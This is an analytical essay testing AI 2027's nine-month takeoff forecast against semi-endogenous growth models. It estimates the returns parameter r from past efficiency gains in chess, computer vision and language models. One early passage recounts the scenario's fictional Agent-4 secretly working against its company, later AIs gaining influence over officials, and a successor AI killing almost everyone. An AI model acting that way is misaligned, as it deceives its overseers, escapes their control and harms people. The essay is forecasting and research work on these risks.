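# AI 2027's takeoff compared with semi-endogenous models of automated software research

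## The two kinds of forecast and the question between them

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could go from writing code better than any human programmer to outperforming people at every intellectual task. In the ending its authors found most plausible, this takes nine months. Almost all the gain comes from better software, and AI systems do most of the research behind it.

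Economists use semi-endogenous growth models to describe technologies that improve through research. In these models, each further gain takes more research than the last. If AI researchers replace human ones, progress may speed up by itself or slow down, depending on the returns parameter r. AI 2027's 2025 forecast was not built on such a model, but it describes the same feedback loop, so one can work out what r the scenario needs and compare it with the value that past progress suggests.

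### Nine months in 2027

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. He wrote the content with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more fun to read. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

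AI 2027's authors meant it as a forecast, but 2027 was only their most likely year for AI of this kind, and their median dates were somewhat later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They were also unsure about the pace within 2027, and thought events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. The pace forecast does not depend on the date forecast. It assumes a very good AI programmer in March 2027 and predicts what follows, so someone who expects that programmer in 2030 can still ask whether the next year would go as AI 2027 describes.

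The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. But software improves only four times faster than it would with human researchers alone, because writing code is not the only slow part of research. This factor of four is the progress multiplier, and the rest of the plot depends on it. By June it is 10, and OpenBrain makes roughly a year of software progress every month. The best human researchers still help, and without people research would go at half the speed. By August the multiplier is 25.

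Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies think at about fifty times human speed, yet the multiplier reaches only about 50 because the company lacks the chips to run all the experiments they could use. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In October a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. The scenario's "race" and "slowdown" endings split at this vote, and all later dates here are from the race ending. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain starts using in November. By December Agent-5 is advising members of Congress and military leaders, and AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. In 2030 Agent-5's successor kills almost everyone.

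Behind the story stands a quantitative supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined four milestones and simulated the time between them.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story | Simulation's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and thirty times faster; 5% of the company's compute runs thirty times as many copies as it has human researchers | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) |
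| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above its median one | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Twice as far above the best professional as that person is above the median one, at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 |

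"Twice as far" refers to a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's labour is worth that of four median researchers, a superintelligent AI researcher is worth sixteen of the best. The story does not match its own table perfectly, since it introduces Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher, under September, a month after the milestone's date. The more important difference is at the bottom of the table, where the story reaches superintelligence four months before the simulation's median. "About a year" is the middle of a very wide range, as the simulation's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

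As of December 2026, AI has not reached the first milestone, judging by what the laboratories publish about their own work. Anthropic grades its research tasks on a scale of automation from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. In August 2026 its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The share in February was under 1%, and Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar unevenness. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models),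 which a superhuman coder would not fail.

### Compute and software

A company can improve its AI by using more computing power, or compute, to train or run its models, or by finding software that gets more out of the compute it already has. Forethought, a research organisation that has applied growth models to AI, counts basically everything other than the hardware as software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This includes the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, methods for getting good data, and scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or work with other models.

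Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which puts both kinds of progress on one scale. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval: five to fourteen months). At that pace, a company that bought no chips for two years would still have eight times the effective compute. Efficiency is only the easily measured part of software progress. Forethought's example of the rest is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation. This was plainly an improvement, but nobody can say how many doublings of efficiency it was worth.

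AI 2027 puts software's share of recent AI progress at about half. In June of the story, a tenfold speed-up in software therefore makes AI progress as a whole only about five times faster, because chips keep arriving at the usual rate.

AI could in principle speed up its own development through better chips instead of better software, but this would be slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a better chip requires building factories and then manufacturing it in large numbers, whereas researchers can use a better algorithm almost at once to train the next model. Alexander describes the slower path in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. AI gets a little smarter and automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, which makes it a little smarter again, and the takeoff lasts decades.

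Forethought calls the fast version a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. It starts with ASARA, Forethought's term for AI that can fully automate AI research and development. The fixed stock of chips might still limit progress, because researchers test new software by running experiments, which use compute. This is a serious objection, and AI 2027 already accounts for part of it by giving Agent-4 a modest multiplier.

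### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. This is an older reason than chip shortages to doubt that the loop would speed up, and it applies even if chips are plentiful.

Computer chips are the best-known case. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density grew at 35% a year throughout, but with 18 times the effort it would have grown 18 times faster if researchers had stayed as productive as they were in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields and in the treatment of cancer and heart disease. Research productivity in seed yields, for example,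 fell by about 5% a year.

The theory came before most of this evidence. In the growth models of the early 1990s, especially Paul Romer's, economic growth comes from people having ideas, and a country with twice as many researchers should grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, because research had expanded enormously and growth had not sped up. He modified Romer's model to fit that history, and the semi-endogenous models are based on his version.

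In semi-endogenous models, growth is endogenous in that it comes from research inside the economy. But if every gain is harder than the last, steady growth requires ever more researchers, and ultimately more people. Long-run growth therefore depends on population growth, which the models take as given from outside, hence "semi". Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that growth could depend less on population growth if machines replace people in the production of ideas.

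### Sooner or later than the last

If AI research were fully automated, improving the software would also increase the number of researchers. Suppose AI does all the work on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is also harder. If that doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last one, it takes less time, and if this pattern continues, progress accelerates. If each doubling requires more than twice as much research as the last, each takes longer, even though the number of researchers keeps growing. The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above one and slows when r is below one.

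No general result in economics puts r above or below one. Jones's estimates for chips imply that each doubling of density took only about 15% more research than the one before. His estimates for the American economy as a whole imply that each doubling of productivity takes about eight times as much research as the one before. Automated research on AI software would accelerate sharply if it behaved like chip design, but would slow down from the first doubling if it behaved like the whole economy. Estimating r for AI software therefore requires data on the history of AI software itself. Forethought used data such as Epoch AI's and concluded that r is probably above one.

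A large progress multiplier is not enough to make progress accelerate. AI 2027 gives an example in which the cost of training a model of some fixed ability halves every year with human researchers, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days. The multiplier makes improvements come sooner but doesn't increase how many there are to find. For progress to accelerate, the multiplier must keep growing, and faster than the improvements get harder.

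The dates in AI 2027 suggest that progress accelerates. The story takes five months to go from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, three more to reach the superintelligent researcher, and one more to reach superintelligence. But the dates alone cannot establish this, because the milestones may not be equally far apart, and the last step could be short simply because it requires less progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland neither stated nor used a value for r, though this is not true of the model that replaced theirs in December 2025. For each step, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI help, and then how much AI would speed them up. Their assumption about returns is implicit in how much longer each step would take humans than the previous one, compared with how much the AI speedup rises between the two steps.

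## Writing down the model and finding when progress accelerates

We need an equation that contains r to work out which value AI 2027 implies. Economists usually start from Jones's 1995 equation for the growth of ideas. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adapted it to AI software and added experiment compute as a second input to research.

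### The law of motion

Their model has a law of motion, which gives the speed of software progress, and a formula for research input:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L with experiment compute C. The constant a only sets the scale, so that the model starts at the right pace.

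Davidson and Houlden count software, S, as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. Many improvements instead make an AI smarter or faster, and such an improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This conversion involves much guesswork, but it keeps the algebra simple. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles L by definition.

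Dividing the law of motion by S gives the growth rate of software. This is easier to think about, because software that grows at a constant rate doubles at regular intervals:

(dS/dt)/S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

The parameters α, λ and β determine how the growth rate responds to more research and to past progress. Davidson and Houlden's median estimates correspond to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25.

Alpha (α) is the weight of labour relative to experiments. At 0.5, a company that doubles its researchers but buys no chips multiplies its research input, R, by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. To double R without buying chips, it needs four times as many researchers. Economists call this kind of mix Cobb-Douglas. It makes the convenient but disputable assumption that more of one input can always make up for less of the other. With equal weights, a company that loses half its experiment compute can make up for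 it by doubling its labour, however little compute it has left. If thinking cannot replace some experiments, the formula overstates how much a company with a fixed stock of chips gains from adding labour.

Lambda (λ) sets the penalty for working in parallel. Two teams may discover the same training trick, and the second discovery is worth nothing. At λ = 0.6, doubling research input makes progress 1.52 times faster instead of twice as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of other research fields that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. The penalty makes less sense for speed, since a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden exempt speed from the penalty when they estimate the initial speed-up, but their law of motion applies it to all later growth in labour.

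Beta (β) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. When β is 0.25, each time software doubles, the same research input produces growth only 0.84 times as fast as before.

### Progress with a constant staff

Suppose that humans do all the research, and that the company neither hires anyone nor buys chips. R is then constant, and the growth rate falls as S rises, so software keeps improving but eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. With β = 0.25, each doubling takes 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as long as the last. If the first takes three months, the tenth takes more than fourteen, and all ten take about six years, instead of the two and a half they would take at a constant growth rate.

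A constant staff could produce accelerating progress only if β were negative, so that each discovery made the next one easier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that estimates of β for industries from farming to semiconductors are far above zero, and that studies of software do not find a negative β either.

A company can keep progress steady by hiring, and the model shows how much hiring it needs. With the median values, doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα) = 2^0.3 = 1.23. Each doubling of software then multiplies it by 0.84. After 1.2 doublings of software, the two effects cancel and growth is back to its original rate. So each doubling of the workforce pays for 1.2 doublings of software before progress is any slower than it was at the start. This number is the returns parameter:

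r = λα/β

### When software supplies the researchers

Now let AI do all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Labour is proportional to software, so L = d · S for some constant d, and research input is (d · S)^α · C^(1−α). Substituting this into the growth rate and collecting all the constants into k gives:

(dS/dt)/S = k · S^(λα − β)

The exponent contains two opposing effects. When software doubles, the company has twice the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), but further improvements are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises with each doubling if λα is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λα is smaller. Since r is λα divided by β, progress accelerates exactly when r is above one. With the median values, the combined effect is 1.23 × 0.84, or about 1.035, so software grows 3.5% faster after each doubling.

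Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They find that progress accelerates when a 1% rise in S raises dS/dt by more than 1%. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, S affects dS/dt directly with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through AI labour with an elasticity of λα. The sum of these elasticities is greater than 1 exactly when λα exceeds β.

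This version makes it easier to add further feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes loops in which one field's research makes another's more productive, and in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. An r below one therefore rules out accelerating progress only for software on a fixed stock of chips. If AI also improves the chips or pays for more of them, the combined loops may accelerate progress even though software alone would not.

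### Two doubling times

The threshold gives the direction of change but not its size. The time software takes to double is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα, which makes β equal to p/r:

next software doubling ÷ last software doubling = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how strongly the pace of research responds to more labour. At p = 0.3, doubling the labour makes research 1.23 times as fast. A small p makes the acceleration gentle even if r is well above one.

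*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a much larger p. Chan and colleagues leave out experiment compute and average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. That makes p 1.40 and r about 1.4. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and the growth rate is ten times higher after 8.5 doublings. With the same r but a p of 0.3, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last, and the tenfold increase would need about 40 doublings. The large p is hard to believe, because a λ above one means that researchers get more done per head when more of them work at once. Chan and colleagues expect duplicated work to reduce output per head.

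AI 2027's forecast is in progress multipliers instead of software doublings, so it needs a second formula. The multiplier compares AI researchers with a human staff of constant size that works on the same software with the same chips. Both groups face equally hard problems, so β drops out of the comparison, and the multiplier is proportional to S^p. With p = 0.3, software has to double 1/p times, about 3.3, before the multiplier doubles. Applying the first formula 1/p times cancels the p in the exponent, which gives the doubling ratio b, the length of one doubling of the multiplier divided by the length of the one before:

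b = 2^(1/r − 1)

For r = 1.2, b is 0.89. The first formula gives 0.97 for the same r, because it covers a single doubling of software, and 0.97 compounded over 3.3 doublings is 0.89. The second formula contains only r, so anyone who knows how quickly a forecast's multiplier doubles can solve for r without guessing α or λ.

At p = 0.3, the multiplier rises 23% with each doubling of software, whatever r is, so it keeps rising even when r is below one and progress is slowing.

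### An example with numbers

Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before full automation, and their median initial speed-up is eightfold. The first doubling after automation therefore takes 0.375 months, or about eleven days. With p = 0.3 and no upper limit on software, the formula gives the following numbers of doublings:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
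|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4% shorter | 9 | 23 | Infinite after 11 months |
| 1 | The same | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.79 | 5.7% longer | 7 | 12 | 19 |

For r = 1.2, the doubling times form a geometric series with ratio 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, 0.375/(1 − 0.966), or about 11 months. The first twenty doublings take five and a half months and make software a million times better. Each later set of twenty takes half as long as the one before.

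Whether r is above or below one hardly matters for the first three months. Even with r = 0.79, software doubles almost 19 times in the first year, compared with four times at the old pace. Progress then slows, but doublings take nearly four years to lengthen back to three months. Most of this comes from the eightfold speed-up, so someone who is confident that r is below one could still expect very unusually fast progress in the first year.

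### What an infinite result means

Mathematicians call the 11-month point a finite-time singularity. It appears because the model holds λ, α and β constant however good software gets. The real values can't stay constant forever. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware runs at a limited speed and that researchers have to solve some problems one after another. They add that r must eventually fall below one because computation has physical limits.

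In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field believes software or intelligence will really become infinite. He reads the singularity as a time before which something missing from the equation must take over. The equation may still be accurate until the last few weeks before then, and so could correctly describe an enormous range of improvement. In the example above, the first half of the time already covers improvement by a factor of a million.

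Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish self-sustaining acceleration, in which a higher level of software means faster growth, from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Acceleration can end early because some parts of software have little room to improve. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its efficiency. Davidson and Houlden account for this by putting a ceiling on software. In their simulations, r falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling, so progress that accelerates at first later slows and stops.

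Even an infinite S would not mean infinite intelligence. S is measured in research labour, and Ord says the standard equation describes a "labour explosion". Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Some measures can also become infinite without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes.

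The assumption that λ is constant is harder to defend than the missing ceiling, because it could fail long before software reaches any limit. It implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

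In Trammell's model, only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and the number rises as tools for dividing and recombining their work improve. If these tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve more slowly still, automation makes growth faster but does not keep it accelerating. An r above one is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model but not sufficient. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast such tools improve, so this is a gap in the argument, though nobody yet knows how large.

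### Different quantities called r

Comparing values of r from different works requires some care, because authors use the letter for different things. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines it as λ/β, as do Chan and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden's r is λα/β, which they write with the subscript "cog" because it counts only cognitive labour. Ord uses r for the power of S in the law of motion once AI does the research, which in his version is 1 + λ − β. The same values, α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, produce three different numbers:

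| Source | Definition of r | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI; Chan and colleagues | λ/β | 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | λα/β | 1.2 |
| Ord | 1 + λ − β | 1.35 |

Each definition has its threshold at one, but only within its own model. Epoch AI, Chan and colleagues and Ord treat labour as the only input to research, which is equivalent to setting α to one. Epoch AI warns that this overstates the case for a singularity if experiments matter and better software doesn't make them much cheaper. If experiments have half the weight, λ/β must exceed two for progress to accelerate. An estimate of λ/β = 1.5 is therefore above the threshold in the labour-only models, but gives r = 0.75 in Davidson and Houlden's model, where progress slows from the first doubling.

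## Estimating r from past efficiency gains

AI has never done all of its own research, so estimates of r rely on data from years when people did it. The usual method counts how many times software efficiency and research input each doubled over the same period. Dividing the software doublings by the input doublings gives λ/β. Multiplying this by α, the weight of labour, gives r for a company that can no longer add chips.

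The division is valid if software improved at a steady pace. In the law of motion, the growth rate of software is proportional to R^λ · S^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. Rearranging gives:

λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research input

If software doubled three times while research input doubled twice, λ/β is 1.5.

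The formula overstates λ/β when progress is slowing and understates it when progress is speeding up. With a constant staff and no new chips, for example, progress slows, but the formula gives an infinite λ/β because software still improves while research input doesn't grow.

### Chess and four other fields

Epoch AI's researchers got their best data from computer chess. *Estimating Idea Production* studies Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much stronger each new version plays. Extra computing time also makes the program stronger, so the researchers could convert a gain in strength into an equivalent gain in computing time. A rise of about 99 points in Elo, the chess rating, is equivalent to doubling the computing time. The researchers measured research input by counting the tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes.

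This gave them 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024, enough to fit λ and β directly without assuming steady progress. They also had to allow for sudden changes, because efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. The fit gave λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so λ/β was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of one, so the chess data are weak evidence against accelerating progress.

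If λ/β is really 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year, as Stockfish's did, can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, so its progress was slowing down. Simply dividing 55 by 23 gives 2.4, which overstates λ/β almost threefold because it ignores this slowdown.

For four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over many years. They measured research input by counting the different people who published papers on the subject. One average rate per field cannot determine both λ and β, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide range of values for λ/β, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, then gave more weight to the values that made the observed progress likely.

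| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | λ/β by simple division | Median λ/β | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

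Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under fixed constraints.

All four medians are above one, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below one, and that field has the crudest data. Epoch's researchers derived its two-year doubling time by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

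Epoch AI gives more weight to chess than to any of these four fields because the chess data are much better. Computer vision is closer to modern AI research, however, and Forethought adjusts that field's value of about 1.4 to make its own forecast.

The threshold of r = 1 is exact only for the efficiency of running an AI, which none of the AI data measure. The computer vision data measure how much compute training takes, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn.

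The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the researchers measured the wrong input. When they refitted Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy, they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two had risen together so smoothly that 67 years of data provided only about three years' worth of information for distinguishing λ from β. The evidence that testing matters in computer chess was much stronger (p = 0.004), but developers may have run more tests because progress looked promising, in which case progress was partly the cause of the testing.

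### Counting the chips

Counting authors leaves out experiment compute, which has grown much faster than the number of researchers. An example with round numbers for language models shows how much the omission matters. Suppose that each year training efficiency improves 3.5-fold, research labour grows 1.6-fold and experiment compute grows fourfold, and that compute has a weight of 0.4 in research and labour the remaining 0.6.

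It is easiest to convert everything into doublings per year:

- Software: 3.5-fold growth is 1.81 doublings.
- Labour: 1.6-fold growth is 0.68 doublings.
- Compute: fourfold growth is 2 doublings.

Research input then doubles 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.21 times a year. Dividing 1.81 by 1.21 gives λ/β = 1.50, and multiplying by labour's weight of 0.6 gives r = 0.90. Because r is below 1, progress would slow down once research was fully automated.

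Counting only researchers would give an r of 1.81/0.68, or 2.7, which implies a sharp acceleration. Including compute lowers the estimate from the same historical data for two reasons. Chips supplied about two thirds of the past growth in research input, and the supply of chips stops growing in a software intelligence explosion, so only labour can increase research input.

If efficiency improves sixfold each year and the inputs grow as before, efficiency doubles 2.58 times a year. This makes λ/β 2.14 and r 1.29, so progress would accelerate. The break-even point (r = 1) is an improvement of slightly more than fourfold a year.

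The weight of 0.4 is a guess about how much researchers depend on compute. It means they would work 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute. If they worked three times slower instead, the weight would be 0.48 and r would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives compute a weight of 0.45, which makes r 0.78 at 3.5-fold progress and 1.12 at sixfold.

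The figure of 1.6 for growth in labour already includes a discount for duplicated work. If better software only adds more copies of an AI, the same discount should apply to the copies, which would lower r from 0.90 to about 0.63. There is also a reason to raise r. More efficient training lets a company make its AIs smarter as well as more numerous, so one doubling of training efficiency may be worth more than one doubling of labour. Forethought makes a large upward adjustment for this.

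Another way to estimate the weights is to look at a company's spending. If markets are competitive, a company should divide its spending between researchers and chips roughly in proportion to what each contributes. OpenAI budgeted about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries in 2024, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting stock given to staff and excluding employees who do no research raises compute's share to about 75%.

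After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency in the field improved about threefold. With a weight of two thirds for compute, these numbers give λ/β = 0.95 and r = 0.32, far below the threshold of one. Counting published papers on language models instead gives a λ/β clearly above one, higher than for computer vision, but the same weight for compute would still bring r below one.

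Neither count of inputs is satisfactory. Counting only OpenAI's researchers leaves out the ideas they take from universities and other companies, as well as the techniques invented for computer vision that language models rely on. University research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. *Estimating Idea Production* describes the same difficulty in chess, where one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing.

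### How fast software improves now

Epoch AI's older estimate is that efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew slightly less than threefold a year. Its data end in 2023, before companies began training language models to reason at length before answering. Most newer estimates are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year. Progress is hard to measure over long periods because AI models soon get nearly full marks on any test, so old and new models are rarely tested on the same ones. The paper places models and tests on a single scale, so it can compare models that have no test in common. Its estimate is higher than earlier ones, but all of them are uncertain enough to be broadly consistent.

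Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold efficiency gains a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike most estimates, this one is meant to include post-training, the later stage when companies teach a model to reason, write code and follow instructions. The interval is so wide because companies often keep their training compute secret and some methods fit a trend to only a handful of models. One such trend implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year.

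More elaborate statistical methods have their own problems. An earlier model from Epoch AI assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated. A simple comparison gives some reassurance. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

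The highest recent estimate is slightly different because it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that this compute fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive this result. Their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. This is a good objection for estimating r, which depends on how fast the best software improves.

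Using the inputs from the worked example, these rates lead to very different values of r:

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | r if labour grows 1.6-fold and compute fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, bottom of its 80% interval | 2-fold | 0.50 |
| Epoch AI, older estimate for 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 0.79 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.29 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.65 |
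| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16- to 60-fold | 2.0–2.9 |
| Epoch AI, top of its 80% interval | 50-fold | 2.8 |

The last column is only a sensitivity test, because the estimates cover different periods and research inputs grew faster in some than in others. But even if everyone agreed on the inputs, uncertainty about the pace of progress would still allow either a clear slowdown or a very sharp acceleration.

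Evidence from Anthropic points towards the higher estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent improvement in the models' abilities to better algorithms. Estimates of efficiency usually start from outsiders' guesses about training compute. If those guesses were too high for the newest models, the models were more efficient than they seemed, and the estimates of progress were too low.

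Anthropic has also published a curve showing how its pretraining loss has fallen over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The curve is more reliable than an outsider's estimate, but it leaves out everything that models learn in the reinforcement learning that follows, which is the part of training that companies have expanded most since reasoning models appeared.

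Progress may not have been steady either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. If software progress sped up in the same way, simple division understates λ/β, the opposite of the error in chess. But the index measures ability, which also depends on compute. The change also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and a single new method can raise the pace for a few years without making later discoveries easier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of coding tasks that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not aimed much of their recent training at tasks of this kind.

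### Gains from data and scale

A tenfold improvement every year would make software a million times more efficient in six years. Epoch AI finds this odd, since GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Better data and larger training runs could explain much of the gain, and both change the estimate of r from past efficiency gains.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the first explanation directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public set of training text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, newer data had made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply,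 the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

That is far below sixfold, partly because Patel and Han left out post-training and the companies' private methods. Still, their result suggests that counts of research input omit something important. AI companies spend billions on data, including payments to outside experts who write and check training examples. If this spending has grown faster than staff and experiment compute, the usual counts understate the growth in research input, and the true r is lower. Automated researchers might make good data themselves, by filtering text or inventing new problems, but they might need data that only people or the physical world can supply.

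Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, is another source of measured progress. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with only 3% of the compute. Because distillation requires a teacher, it helps a company reach a level that another model has already reached. It therefore inflates estimates of catch-up progress more than it helps the leading company move ahead.

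Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models today, with the LSTM, which it replaced. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

Most of that efficiency gain comes from just two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers took years to notice the imbalance partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

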